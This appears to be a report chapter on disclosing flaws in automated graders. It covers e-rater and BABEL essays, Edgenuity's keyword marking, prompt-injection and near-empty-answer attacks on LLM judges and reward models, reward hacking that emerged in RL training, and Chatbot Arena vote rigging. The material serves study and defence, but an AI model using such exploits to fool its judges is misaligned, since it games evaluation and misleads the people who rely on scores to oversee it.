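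The real GRE also has human readers. According to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS used e-rater only to check their scores. If e-rater's score was close to the human reader's, the human score stood, and if not, a second person read the essay. Under that rule, a student gains nothing by fooling the program. But in 2020 Perelman quoted an ETS web page that said ETS averaged the two scores when they closely agreed. If a reader gave a weak essay 3, e-rater gave it 4, and ETS counted that as close agreement, the final mark would be 3 under the first rule and 3.5 under the second. Perhaps ETS changed its practice between the two accounts, or perhaps one of them was wrong, but an applicant who read both could not have known how much e-rater's score counted.

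### How the company answered

ETS first responded by restricting access. Perelman reports that ETS would let him use e-rater for further research only if it could review his publications and have its name and products removed from them. Carbone (2014), in *Why ETS Might Not Want to Let Les Perelman In*, found the company's caution understandable, arguing that a consumer magazine buys a product and tests it in normal use, whereas Perelman wanted to show that e-rater could fail on essays no student would write. Carbone suggested paying for the classroom version and studying it with a real class.

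In e-mails that Carbone published, Perelman replied that the terms of use for that version banned publishing research without ETS's permission. He had proposed only a comparison with Microsoft Word's grammar checker, and had offered to show ETS his results in advance and discuss them. If his account is right, ETS's conditions blocked a moderate study of ordinary student writing but did not stop BABEL, whose makers had bought practice tests like any other customer.

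A technical response came four years later. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, used the public generator to make 106,239 essays on 100 exam topics. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none of them. A 2016 version gave many of them lower scores, but the scores were still far too high.

Cahill and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into groups, to distinguish BABEL essays from genuine ones with similar scores. It made no mistakes on 41,260 essays that it had not seen in training. The task was easier than this result suggests, because BABEL essays used so many more rare words than students do that the two groups barely overlapped on e-rater's measure of vocabulary. The scoring formula had rewarded those extreme values, but the classifier could use them to detect fake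 essays.

A detector also has to avoid flagging honest students' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90, or about one in 4,800. (The figure of 76 in the abstract covers only one of the five writing tasks.) Human readers had already given 89 of the 90 the lowest mark or declared them unscorable. In an important exam, a flagged essay goes to another human reader, so a false alarm should do little damage.

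These results are good, but only for recognising BABEL essays. The researchers accept that essays with a smaller share of nonsense would be harder to catch. They also tried a more general measure of whether an essay's words belong together. It separated most BABEL essays from real ones on four writing tasks, but on the fifth the two groups overlapped considerably. Nobody outside ETS can repeat the work exactly because the essays and the software are private. ETS later patented the detector, with Cahill, Chodorow and Flor as the inventors (*Developing An E-rater Advisory To Detect Babel-generated Essays*, 2023).

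Perelman called the detector a solution in search of a problem, because no student could use BABEL in an exam. He also pointed out that the underlying scores remained high. A commentary from the National Education Policy Center accused ETS of trying to catch its critics when it should have improved the grader. That is a little harsh, since Cahill and colleagues also called for features that capture meaning. But the detector blocks one way of fooling the grader and leaves the original flaw mostly in place.

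Publishing the attack still helped the program's maintainer. Cahill and colleagues could build their detector because a free tool supplied more than 100,000 examples of the attack. They wrote that developers will not think of everything and partly "rely on the writing community to identify potential weaknesses". Publication also mattered to people deciding whether to use such programs. Australia indefinitely postponed automated marking of the writing in its national school tests, and a teachers' union honoured Perelman for his part in that decision.

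### Edgenuity: a weakness that spread by word of mouth

In the autumn of 2020, a mother and her son found a flaw in how Edgenuity, an online learning platform, graded short answers. More than 20,000 American schools were using the platform six months into the pandemic, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. Lazare Simmons, aged 12, got 50 out of 100 for his first short answer in history. The mark arrived in under a second, too fast for a teacher to have graded it, according to Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded By AI*, which draws on a report in The Verge. His mother, the history professor Dana Simmons, compared his work with the model answers that the platform displayed afterwards and concluded that the program was checking for expected keywords. He soon got full marks for answers that were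 partly just lists of terms.

She described the problem in public, and The Independent and Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* (2020), among others, spread the story. This was full disclosure, since there was no private report or embargo and the articles explained enough for any pupil to copy the method.

The company did not respond to a request for comment, according to the newsletter Back In The Day (2023), although its help pages outlined how the marking worked. It is unclear whether it changed anything afterwards. A user was still describing marking by keyword in November 2022 on a consumer website, in SmartCustomer's *How does it automatically grade the short answer questions* (2019), but anonymous posts are weak evidence and this one may have been out of date.

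On the same page, someone asked in June 2019 how the program marked short answers, and another user gave the essential explanation in April 2020, five months before the newspapers did. The press coverage therefore gave little extra help to pupils who had already searched for the answer, but it reached many who had never thought to ask. It also reached teachers and parents, who could do something about the marking. Short answers were only a small part of the work on the platform, which limited the damage to final grades. The reports do not include a count of the pupils who used the trick.

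An embargo would have been hard to justify. Simmons's son had lost marks by answering honestly, before anyone in the family tried to game the system. The grader could mark down pupils who understood the history but didn't use the expected words, and it could pass pupils who knew only the vocabulary. For those who understood the history, learning how the grader worked was partly a way to get a fair mark.

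### Language models write the essays, and may mark them

Students outside an exam hall no longer need a program like BABEL, because language models can write essays that make sense and score well. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (*AI-generated Essays*, 2024) had ten models write GRE essays, which were scored by both e-rater and human readers. The two best models, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o, averaged 4.78 and 4.67 out of 6, and far stronger models have since replaced both. Detecting nonsense is little help against such essays, and the problem is now determining who wrote an essay rather than whether it is good. ETS's *AI Assisted Writing Implications for Automated Scoring* treats this mainly as a difficulty for unsupervised work, since invigilators can keep AI tools out of an exam.

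A school could also use a language model for marking. It should be much better than e-rater at noticing gibberish, but researchers have found other ways to fool LLMs that judge AI models. Its marking rule would also be harder to work out. Simmons worked out Edgenuity's rule at home by comparing a few answers, but a language model has no short list of keywords for a parent to discover.

### What graded people are entitled to know

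People who are graded have a stronger claim to know about flaws in the scoring than most readers of scores have. A student usually can't choose another grader and may lose a university place because of a wrong mark, while a buyer who distrusts a benchmark can look for other evidence about a model.

*Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, published by the National Council of Teachers of English in 2013, argues that when students can game a program, it separates them by whether they know and can use the tricks rather than by how well they write. Perelman adds that coaching companies know what e-rater rewards and already sell the tricks. Secrecy therefore mostly disadvantages applicants who can't afford a course and who believe the official advice to concentrate on critical thinking.

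Some evidence suggests that coaching predates BABEL. Wendler and Bridgeman report that, on tests from 2006 and 2007, e-rater scored essays from mainland China more than half a standard deviation higher than human readers did. Essays from Taiwan showed no such gap, so language alone doesn't explain it. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools which drill students in memorised passages might be responsible. A later ETS analysis also pointed to e-rater's lenient scoring of grammar and high scores for long essays. In response, ETS recommended using e-rater as a check on human marks, so that the gap could not directly affect the results.

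The objection to publishing a flaw is that doing so may hurt the honest students it is supposed to protect. If more people use a trick, students who refuse to use it fall in the ranking, and teachers come under pressure to teach it. Critics' work does reach coaches. *A Few More E-Rater Notes*, on the test-preparation site TOEFL Resources, quotes Perelman's article. But coaching companies have the money and motive to find such flaws anyway, and a free explanation removes part of the advantage their customers paid for.

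Testing companies have long had to separate what they may keep secret from what they must tell the public. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing the Testers* reported that by about 1980 some American states had passed laws requiring them to disclose test answers. In 1994, ETS sued the coaching company Kaplan for sending 22 people to sit a new computerised GRE. Kaplan settled in 1998, paying $150,000 and promising not to memorise and reproduce ETS's questions again, according to Education Week (1998). Kerckhoffs's advice supports secrecy about questions still in use, because ETS can write new ones. A flaw in the scoring, however, affects everyone the program marks until someone repairs it.

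Students need to know that a program marks their work, how much its score counts, what it tends to overrate or underrate, and how to get a human to look again. Their right to know doesn't cover every detail in the disclosure table, such as a program that generates essays to fool the grader. With a simple grader, however, even a warning may give away the exploit, as it did with Edgenuity, where anyone who understood the rule could use it. In such cases, warning students first and explaining the flaw later doesn't work. A school can start protecting its honest students the same day by having a teacher read the answers, without waiting for the company to fix its software.

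## Attacks on LLM judges and reward models published with their code

An LLM judge reads its instructions and the work it is grading as one stretch of text. This weakness can also affect language models that review scientific papers or score agents. In October 2024 a team in Singapore exploited it in LLM judges to get top scores for a model that answered none of the questions, and published everything needed to repeat the result. Other teams that attacked LLM judges and reward models made different choices about what to release and whom to tell.

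### One answer to every question

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, built what they call a null model. It ignores the question and always returns the same text. If M is the model and I is any instruction, then

M(I) = c

where c is a fixed text that answers nothing. A human marker would never prefer it to a real answer.

The team tried the attack on three benchmarks that developers use as a quick substitute for human votes, which can take weeks or months to collect. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 instructions. For each one, a version of GPT-4 from November 2023 compares the model's answer with a reference answer and picks the better one. The headline score is the length-controlled win rate, an estimate of how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the reference answers. This corrects for LLM judges' tendency to favour long answers. Arena-Hard-Auto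 makes similar comparisons on 500 instructions, and MT-Bench has 80 instructions and scores answers from 1 to 10.

The team first had ChatGPT write persuasive texts that argued for their own quality, but GPT-4 gave the ones they submitted win rates below 1%. Text produced by automated search alone also failed. The successful version, which the team wrote by hand and then improved with an automated search, made the judge confuse submitted text with its own instructions.

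| Benchmark | Null model, written by hand | Null model, after search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled win rate) | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto (win rate) | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The null model's lead on Arena-Hard-Auto is well within the margin of error. On AlpacaEval it leads the best verified model by 29 points, but leads the best community entry, which scored 78.5%, by only 8. Without the length correction, the null model won 76.9% of comparisons and that community entry won 77.6%. The correction was meant to fix a known bias, but it raised the null model's score, which came from a different exploit, because the null model's answer was short.

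Keeping the test questions secret would not have stopped this, because the team tuned the answer on a different, public set of instructions, not AlpacaEval's own. They also tested a benchmark that keeps its exact instructions to the judge private and publishes only paraphrases. An answer tuned on the paraphrases still won 92.1% of the time under the real instructions, with a small open model, Llama 3 8B, as the judge. A filter that rejects improbable-looking text also failed, because the hand-written answer passed it. Kerckhoffs's advice to keep secret only what is easy to replace is hard to apply here, because the weakness is in how the judge processes text, and a benchmark can't replace that every month.

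The exploit's success depended on the judge. The hand-written answer won only 2.9% and 0.4% of comparisons with two Llama 3 models as judges, perhaps because they followed instructions less closely than GPT-4 did. After a separate search against each model, the win rate was about 95% for both.

### Full release, and a label on the leaderboard

Zheng and colleagues printed the winning text in their paper and put the code online. In their ethics statement, they acknowledge that others could misuse the method but say they published it to raise awareness: "we disclose these vulnerabilities to foster more reliable and secure evaluation practices". They do not mention warning the maintainers first.

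In the GitHub thread *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), the paper's first author, posting as xszheng2020, linked to the finished paper and asked for the null model to be added to the leaderboard. The maintainer replied that such an entry would not normally be acceptable, but that "it clearly has some value to tell people about potential issues." The team suggested giving the entry a special mark. The maintainer asked them to post the full text of the model's answer in a separate file so that people could find it, then accepted the entry on 23 October 2024 with "(adversarial)" in its name.

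The label put a warning where people read the scores, which a paper can't do. But the thread contains no change to the judge or its instructions, so the same judge would have graded the next entry.

Neither the paper nor the thread reports anyone using the exploit to promote a model. Anyone who copied it exactly would be easy to catch, because all 805 answers would be identical and the maintainer has the text. Zheng and colleagues warn that someone determined to cheat could use a language model to write a less conspicuous version.

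Withholding only the code would have achieved little, because the hand-written text already beat the best verified model on AlpacaEval and any reader can copy it from a figure. A more cautious release in October 2024 would have named the benchmarks, the general weakness and the scores, but shared the text privately with the three benchmark teams. Readers of the scores would have been warned just as early. Outsiders would have had to trust the reported 86.5% for a while, although each benchmark team could have confirmed it with one run.

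It is less clear what the benchmark teams would have done with the extra time. They control the judge's instructions, but OpenAI controls the underlying model. A browser's vendor can patch it alone, while fixing an LLM judge may require two organisations to act, and nobody has agreed which is responsible.

### Releasing a repair with the attack

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found their exploit by accident. They were training a model by reinforcement learning, with an LLM judge that compared each answer to a reference answer:

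J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}

Here q is the question, a\* the reference answer and o the model's answer. The model received a reward of 1 for a YES and 0 for a NO. During one run, the training collapsed. The model's answers shrank to a few stock words with no solution, and the judge kept marking them correct. The model had found this exploit by trial and error during training.

The team then gave ten such near-empty answers to ten existing judges on five sets of questions. Llama 3 70B wrongly accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, and Qwen2.5-72B, the judge in the collapsed run, did so 66.8% of the time. The average rates were lower for the commercial models, at 14.6% for GPT-4o, 12.4% for Claude 4 and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Rates for individual answers and question sets were sometimes much higher. For example, Claude 4 accepted one of the answers on 57.7% of the questions in one mathematics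 set.

To fix this, they took 20,000 questions from an existing training set, had a model write a solution to each, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it as incorrect. They checked that none of the ten test answers appeared among these sentences. Then they added the new examples to the 160,000 already in the set and trained a new reward model, Master-RM, in two sizes. The smaller one accepted the ten answers 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% at worst. It also agreed with human markers as closely as GPT-4o did, so it was not simply rejecting everything.

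The repair itself helped less than these figures suggest. A predecessor trained on just the original 160,000 examples already accepted only 1.1% on average and 11.5% at worst, while the general-purpose model that both started from accepted 12.6%. Most of the protection seems to have come from training a model specifically to grade answers.

Zhao and colleagues printed the ten answers and promised to release the repaired models with all 180,000 training examples. In their ethics statement, they call this "responsible disclosure", a term that in software security usually means telling the vendor before publishing. They don't mention notifying OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models they had tested, and they justify publication by pointing to the tools that came with it.

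That argument is reasonable for readers who train models with their own judge, since they can switch to the repaired one without waiting for a vendor. Companies that rent a commercial judge, and leaderboard operators tied to a particular one, get the warning but can't simply switch.

### Telling the vendor first

The RobustJudge team came closest to the practice of software security by reporting its findings to Alibaba before publishing them. The team's paper, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, reports that standard attacks had almost no effect on PAI-Judge, Alibaba's commercial service. However, a combination of two techniques earned high scores for answers that deserved close to zero, both from the ordinary version and from the premium one, which runs on a larger model.

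The paper explains the combination in general terms, and the framework's code is public. But the team doesn't say when it reported the flaw to Alibaba, how long the embargo lasted or whether the flaw was fixed, so PAI-Judge customers can't tell whether it was still open when the paper appeared. Project Zero routinely publishes its reporting dates and deadlines, and researchers who attack graders could do the same with no downside.

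Maintainers without a research staff may find the team's tests of defences more useful than the attack on PAI-Judge. The team tried three programs for detecting manipulated answers on samples where guessing would be right half the time. The best was right 66% of the time, and the other two were close to 50%. The wording of the judge's instructions mattered a good deal. With a Mistral model as the judge, three of the attacks succeeded 62% of the time on average under one published set of instructions and 17.5% under a set the team had optimised. Maintainers can reword a judge's instructions without help from the company that made the model, though the new wording did not help every judge equally.

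### Entering the exploit in a competition

TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a series of evaluations in which research groups test search systems on shared questions. In 2024, one of its tracks received 77 entries from 19 teams. An LLM judge called UMBRELA graded the retrieved passages for all 301 questions, and human assessors fully graded those for 27 of the questions. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) concluded that UMBRELA's judgements could replace fully manual ones, although UMBRELA graded more leniently than the human assessors.

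A team from the University of Waterloo designed one of the entries to subvert the automatic judge, according to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024). The entry ordered its results using a language model's relevance judgments, so in effect one language model was grading the output of another. It ranked fifth under UMBRELA and 28th under the human assessors.

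The argument for replacing people rested on a high rank correlation. Kendall's τ compares two rankings by counting the pairs of systems that both put in the same order (A) and the pairs they put in opposite orders (D):

τ = (A − D) / (A + D)

Across all systems, τ was 0.89, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in eighteen. Among the top 20 systems it was 0.51, or about one pair in four. Weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall figure, but researchers who want to know whether a new method beats the best existing one care about the ranking of the top systems.

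Clarke and Dietz also simulated every team using UMBRELA to reorder its results before submitting them. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 out of 1 under UMBRELA, but only 0.68 to 0.72 under the human assessors. Among the top five, τ fell to −0.40, meaning the two rankings put most pairs of systems in opposite order.

This exploit is hard to condemn as cheating, because reordering results this way also improves a search system. In the simulation it consistently raised scores under human assessment, and another Waterloo entry that reordered the track's baseline results rose from ninth place to fourth with the human assessors. An honest team could adopt the method for good reasons and unintentionally spoil the measurement. An embargo could not have prevented that, because the idea was obvious to anyone who knew how the grading worked.

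The entry had a lot in its favour as a way of publishing a flaw. It tested the grader in a real evaluation and revealed little that participants did not already know. People were also marking some of the same questions, which limited the damage. But there were only 27 questions, and Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that some of the differences in rank could be noise. They discussed their concerns with some of the researchers behind the original claim, who gave them early access to the data. They don't say whether the organisers knew the entry's purpose when they accepted it. This would matter to anyone who wanted to copy the approach, because an undeclared entry would mislead everyone who read the ranking until its makers explained it.

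### What unmeasured errors cost safety research

Safety researchers use LLM judges to test attacks that try to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The judge reads each answer and decides whether it is harmful, and the attack's success rate is the share of requests for which at least one answer counts as harmful. Developers had validated these judges on ordinary outputs, where the judges agreed well with people, but nobody had systematically measured how they performed on the strange text that attacks produce.

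*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares LLM judgements with human labels on 6,642 answers. The answers came from running five attack methods against four open models, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. One LLM judge filtered the answers, and people then rated those it had flagged on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. The raters considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful. They counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even when its instructions would not have worked, so a stricter definition would have given a lower figure.

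The researchers then gave four other judges a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average the judges did only slightly better than a coin toss. Combining them did not solve the problem, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

The comparison with a coin toss applies only to answers that one judge had already flagged, because people labelled no others. This sample leaves out the many plain refusals that any judge would get right, so accuracy over all answers would be much higher. The published success rates are still in doubt, because researchers count flagged answers as successes.

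A simple correction multiplies the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If an attack reported 80% success and its judge had the 22% precision found in the pooled sample, the corrected rate would be about 18%. The actual correction varies by attack, so it can reverse a ranking. In one comparison, an attack called Best-of-N ranked strongest before the correction and weakest after it.

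Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and needs only one flagged answer. Suppose, as an illustration, that a judge wrongly flags a harmless answer with probability f, independently each time. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tries is

1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>

If f is one in 10,000 and n is 10,000, this comes to 63%. Even with a judge that is almost perfect on single answers, the attack could appear to have broken most of the models it was tried on.

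Some of these attacks were designed to defeat chatbots but also exploited the judge as a side effect, which didn't require anyone to be dishonest. Earlier researchers had reported separate weaknesses in safety judges, but without human labels nobody could tell how much those weaknesses had distorted the published rates. Until someone collected those labels, an attack that mostly fooled the judge could pass for progress, and people may have spent effort defending against it.

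### Does publication lead to repair?

There is little public evidence that the vendors and benchmark teams in these cases fixed the flaws, although researchers who publish exploits in full usually expect publication to lead to a fix. AlpacaEval added a label, and the RobustJudge paper reports no change at Alibaba. In March 2026, Al Masoud and colleagues still listed near-empty answers among the known weaknesses of LLM judges, but a survey of past papers would list them even if they had been fixed.

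The most informative test examines the repair that Zhao and colleagues released. In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) wrote a program that searches for short, natural-looking texts that a judge accepts as correct. They compared the texts it found with the ten published answers on four sets of questions. The table gives the share of questions on which at least one exploit succeeded, from the lowest set to the highest.

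| Judge | Ten published exploits | Newly found exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Six general-purpose models | 14% to 99% | 69% to 100% |
| Omni-Judge, a specialised judge | 0% to 0.3% | 49% to 99.8% |
| Predecessor of Master-RM | 0% to 0.6% | 2.3% to 10.8% |
| Master-RM, the repaired model | 0% to 0.02% | 2.3% to 9.6% |

Master-RM resisted the published answers almost completely and the new ones fairly well. But its predecessor, trained without the extra 20,000 examples, resisted the new ones nearly as well. The extra examples removed the remaining weakness to the published answers but added little protection against unpublished exploits. ETS's detector for BABEL essays had a similar limit.

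The comparison also favored the new exploits, because there were often hundreds of them and only ten earlier ones, and a judge failed a question if any exploit in the set worked. A typical new exploit used alone fooled the general-purpose judges about 30% of the time. When Li and colleagues added the exploits to real but wrong solutions, which are closer to what a model in training would produce, Master-RM accepted none of them.

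The results for Omni-Judge are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues found that it accepted the ten published answers 14.3% of the time on average and 54% in the worst case. Li and colleagues found almost no failures with the same answers, perhaps because the two teams worded the judge's instructions differently. A maintainer who tested Omni-Judge only in Li and colleagues' set-up would have concluded that the published flaw did not affect it, even though a new search would have broken it almost completely.

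The failures of the general-purpose models show that older judges remain vulnerable, which matters because benchmarks keep using older judges so that scores stay comparable. The failures don't prove that the models' developers ignored the warning, since most of these models came out before Zhao and colleagues published in July 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since.

Published examples can still help someone who is willing to do the repair. Li and colleagues retrained Omni-Judge in several ways and tested each version on exploits it had not seen:

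| Examples used in retraining | Wrong acceptances |
|---|---|
| None | 30.4% |
| The new exploits, sampled without regard to type | 32.3% |
| The ten published by Zhao and colleagues | 15% |
| The new exploits, balanced across nine types | 10.0% |

Ten public examples halved one judge's error. A much larger collection did not reduce it until the researchers sorted the examples, so a maintainer may gain more from a varied set than from a long list. Other judges, however, improved without any sorting.

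Li and colleagues planned to release their collection only to people who register, a version of Swire's selective sharing. Their paper includes at least one working example, so registration restricts access to most of the collection but not to the basic idea.

In the experiment most relevant to withholding exploits, they also trained models by reinforcement learning without giving them any exploits. Training collapsed into false rewards in 8 of 20 runs with an ordinary judge, and in none with a judge hardened against the collected exploits. Secrecy could not have prevented those eight collapses, because the models found the exploits themselves. It could help on a public leaderboard, where people submitting entries can copy a published text the day it appears.

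## Vote manipulation on Chatbot Arena: three teams and one weakness

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by the votes of visitors to its website rather than with an LLM judge, but by October 2024 three research teams had found much the same way to rig the rankings. Two of the teams told the site's operators months before publishing. The third tried part of its attack on the live site and published first.

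### How blind votes become a ranking

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt and sees answers from two models, which the site chooses and labels only A and B. The visitor votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad", and only then sees the models' names. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that hiding the names keeps people from judging a model by its reputation.

The operators turn the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that model a beats model b depends on the gap between their scores r:

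P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(r<sub>b</sub> − r<sub>a</sub>)/400</sup>)

A model that is 100 points ahead of another should win 64% of the time. A program finds the scores that best fit all the votes, then ranks the models by score.

People read and vote on the answers on Chatbot Arena, so it is not an automated grader in the strict sense, but a program counts the votes with no information about why people cast them. Someone can therefore raise a model's rank without improving its answers, and anyone who discovers how must decide whether to publish the method, just like someone who finds a flaw in an LLM judge. Errors in the ranking also affect automated graders. Zhao, Rush and Goyal point out in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) that the developers of AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and similar benchmarks cite agreement with Chatbot Arena as evidence that their LLM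 judges work.

Companies that advertise their rank are not the only ones who can profit from the ranking, because people with no model of their own can bet on it in prediction markets. One market, which Struct lists as *will mistral ai have the top ai model on december 31*, attracted $447,000 of trading from 531 people and paid out according to the Arena leaderboard.

### Three teams, five months

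The ranking's reliability depends on the answers being anonymous. Someone who can tell which answer came from a particular model can consistently vote for or against that model. The operators knew that answers could reveal their source, and they already discarded votes where an answer gave the model's name. All three teams showed that a model can be recognised even when it doesn't name itself.

Huang, Nasr and colleagues were the first to report the problem, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). Members of the team, which included researchers from Google and several universities, contacted Chatbot Arena's operators in August 2024. The two groups then met regularly. The operators supplied a simulation of their ranking, and three of them became co-authors.

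Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, say that they disclosed the threat in September 2024, but they do not say how the operators replied. Four of the six authors also worked on the null model, which they published a month later without mentioning any private warning. Perhaps they thought a live public ranking needed more care than a benchmark that anyone can run.

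Zhao, Rush and Goyal, at Cornell University, give no date for a private report to Chatbot Arena's operators. But they thank the operators for comments on a draft, so the operators had seen the work before it was published.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Huang's team reports the weakness privately |
| September 2024 | Min's team does the same |
| 13 October 2024 | Zhao's team casts 100 automated votes on the live site |
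| December 2024 | Zhao's team publishes |
| January 2025 | Huang's team publishes, followed by Min's team with its code |

The first two reports arrived about a month apart, which fits the pattern in software, where rediscoveries tend to come soon after the first discovery. Because the reports were private, readers of the leaderboard went about four months without a warning.

### Rigging a copy of the leaderboard

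Most of the evidence comes from simulation. The operators had published their ranking code and many past votes, so anyone could rebuild the leaderboard. A researcher fits the scores to the real votes, adds some invented ones, refits the scores and counts how many places the chosen model has moved. Any change must come from the invented votes, whereas on the live site real votes would keep arriving during the test and make the effect harder to measure. A simulation also avoids misleading people who read the real leaderboard, and the researcher can repeat it under different assumptions.

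Huang's team worked with about 1.7 million past votes. It could recognise most of its 22 test models with more than 95% accuracy, and it estimated that roughly a thousand votes could change the ranking. The number depended on the model and on how far the gamer wanted to move it:

| Model | Change in rank | Votes for the model | Prompts sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
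| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Llama 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The last column is much larger because the gamer can't choose which models appear and has to keep sending prompts until the right one appears. Models near the bottom were easier to move because they usually had fewer votes.

The 95% figure comes from tests in which half the answers were the target model's. On a site with more than a hundred models, any one model appears in fewer than 2% of battles, so at that accuracy most of the gamer's identifications would be wrong. The mistaken votes would be spread across many other models and probably do the target little harm. But the vote counts in the table match how often the target would really appear, so they seem to leave out the mistaken votes. A real gamer would cast more votes than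 the table shows and would be easier to notice.

Min and colleagues used a similar number of past votes and a more efficient strategy. They report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank. Min's team counts every battle the gamer takes part in, so their figure is comparable with the last column of the table rather than with Huang's thousand. On that measure, the improvement is large. Bigger moves still took many votes. When the simulated gamer knew every model's name, 20,000 votes lifted the test models by about ten places on average. These models started around 92nd, so the result is weak evidence about the top of the table, where rank matters most commercially.

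In a more realistic simulation with hidden names and only 25 models, two versions of the strategy raised the favoured model by about five places and three places on average. Voting only when the favoured model appeared raised it by fewer than two. Min's team also set aside a tenth of the real votes to represent other people voting at the same time. Adding 100,000 of these votes reduced the gain by only about one place.

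Zhao, Rush and Goyal worked with a smaller public set of 55,000 votes. When they rigged a tenth of it in favour of Mistral 7B, the model rose from 36th to 29th. That took 5,500 votes, but a tenth of the two million votes the live site had collected by October 2024 would be about 200,000. More worryingly, two of the three test models moved by five places when the team simply replaced a tenth of the votes with random ones, to imitate bored visitors. Bored voters are hard to filter out because careful people disagree too. Four computer science students with clear instructions and unlimited time agreed only slightly when they rated answers to open-ended questions.

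### The test on the live site

A simulation can't show whether the live site would accept the votes. Huang's team claims its main result only for a site without bot protection or other defences, which the live site had. Zhao's team therefore wrote a program that sent 100 prompts to the live site and voted after each one. The site accepted the votes, although it used two commercial services to block bots.

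The program voted for a tie every time, to avoid contaminating the data. Ties still affect a Bradley-Terry ranking, because they pull the two models' scores towards each other. In one of Min's simulations, thousands of ties between other models lowered the favoured models by about three places on average. But 100 ties among two million votes would make no noticeable difference, and the program had to vote to show that the site accepted automated votes.

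In the live test, about a fifth of the answers came from a family of models that its developer released two days later. The site seems to have been showing new models more often to collect votes quickly, which a simulation with evenly chosen models would miss. Huang's estimates of how many prompts an attacker needs may therefore be too high for a model at launch.

It is unclear whether 18,000 votes would get through just because 100 did, since the operators limited daily votes per internet address and looked for unusual voters afterwards. The paper doesn't say whether the operators had agreed to the test. Asking them first would have taken little effort, and they could then have removed the votes.

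### What a defence has to achieve

No defence can stop a gamer who pays enough real people to vote. Huang and colleagues therefore measure defences by how much they add to the price of an attack:

cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × c<sub>account</sub> + N × c<sub>action</sub> + c<sub>detector</sub>

N is the number of actions the attack needs, and m is the number each account can take before the site blocks it. The three c's are the prices of an account, of an action and of building the program that recognises the model. The brackets round up to a whole number of accounts. With no defences, one account is enough and actions are almost free, so the total is about $440, the price of the recognition program. Requiring logins raises the price of each account, and limiting votes means the attacker needs more accounts.

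Another defence is to ignore prompts that someone has already used. Huang's team estimates that this would add about $2.20 per action, because the attacker would have to train a new recognition program for every prompt. Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet up one place would then cost about $40,000, and moving it to the top about $450,000. But Min's recognition program picked the right model out of 25 about 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen in training. The $2.20 estimate is therefore probably too high, and anyone who read only Huang's paper would trust this defence too much.

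Looking for suspicious voters worked against careless manipulators in both teams' simulations, but manipulators could use the public leaderboard to imitate ordinary voters. Huang's team tested a countermeasure in which the operators publish slightly inaccurate scores and look for people whose votes follow the errors. Larger errors caught more manipulators but also made the ranking worse for everyone else. Min's team tried discarding votes that contradicted the expected winner. Even with the strictest version, the target model gained six or seven places, compared with nine or ten without the filter.

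### The argument from marginal risk

Huang and colleagues note in their ethics statement that similar work had already begun to appear, citing Zhao's. They conclude that "there is little marginal increase in risk from releasing our paper."

The reasoning is sound when the earlier publication already lets the same people carry out the same attack. Describing a known method again may then offer attackers almost no extra help, while giving maintainers a better measurement or a fix.

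This defence fits the case only partly. Zhao's method needed access to a model's internal probabilities, so it mainly suited a company promoting its own model. Huang's worked for anyone who could send the model questions, including a competitor who wanted to push it down. Elsewhere in the paper, Huang's team stresses how much further its study goes, with 22 models against fewer than five and 1.7 million votes against 55,000. Scientists and gamers both want to know how well the attack works, so it is hard to argue that a paper adds a lot for scientists and almost nothing for gamers. A better defence of the release is that the operators had known for five months and helped write the paper, which also describes ways to make the attack more expensive.

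Min's team doesn't make that argument, which would have been harder for it to defend because it published a more efficient strategy and the code to repeat every experiment. In its impact statement, the team accepts that people could exploit the work to promote their own models, and asks others to build stronger defences. But the code also lets Chatbot Arena's operators and outside researchers test a new filter against the attack before relying on it.

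The argument becomes dangerous when several teams apply it before any of them has published. Suppose the first of three papers gives people gaming the leaderboard 10 units of uplift and each later paper adds 1, for a total of 12. If every team assumes that another will publish first, each counts only 1 unit for itself, and together they account for 3 of the 12. No team then has a reason to wait, and any embargo ends when the least patient team publishes.

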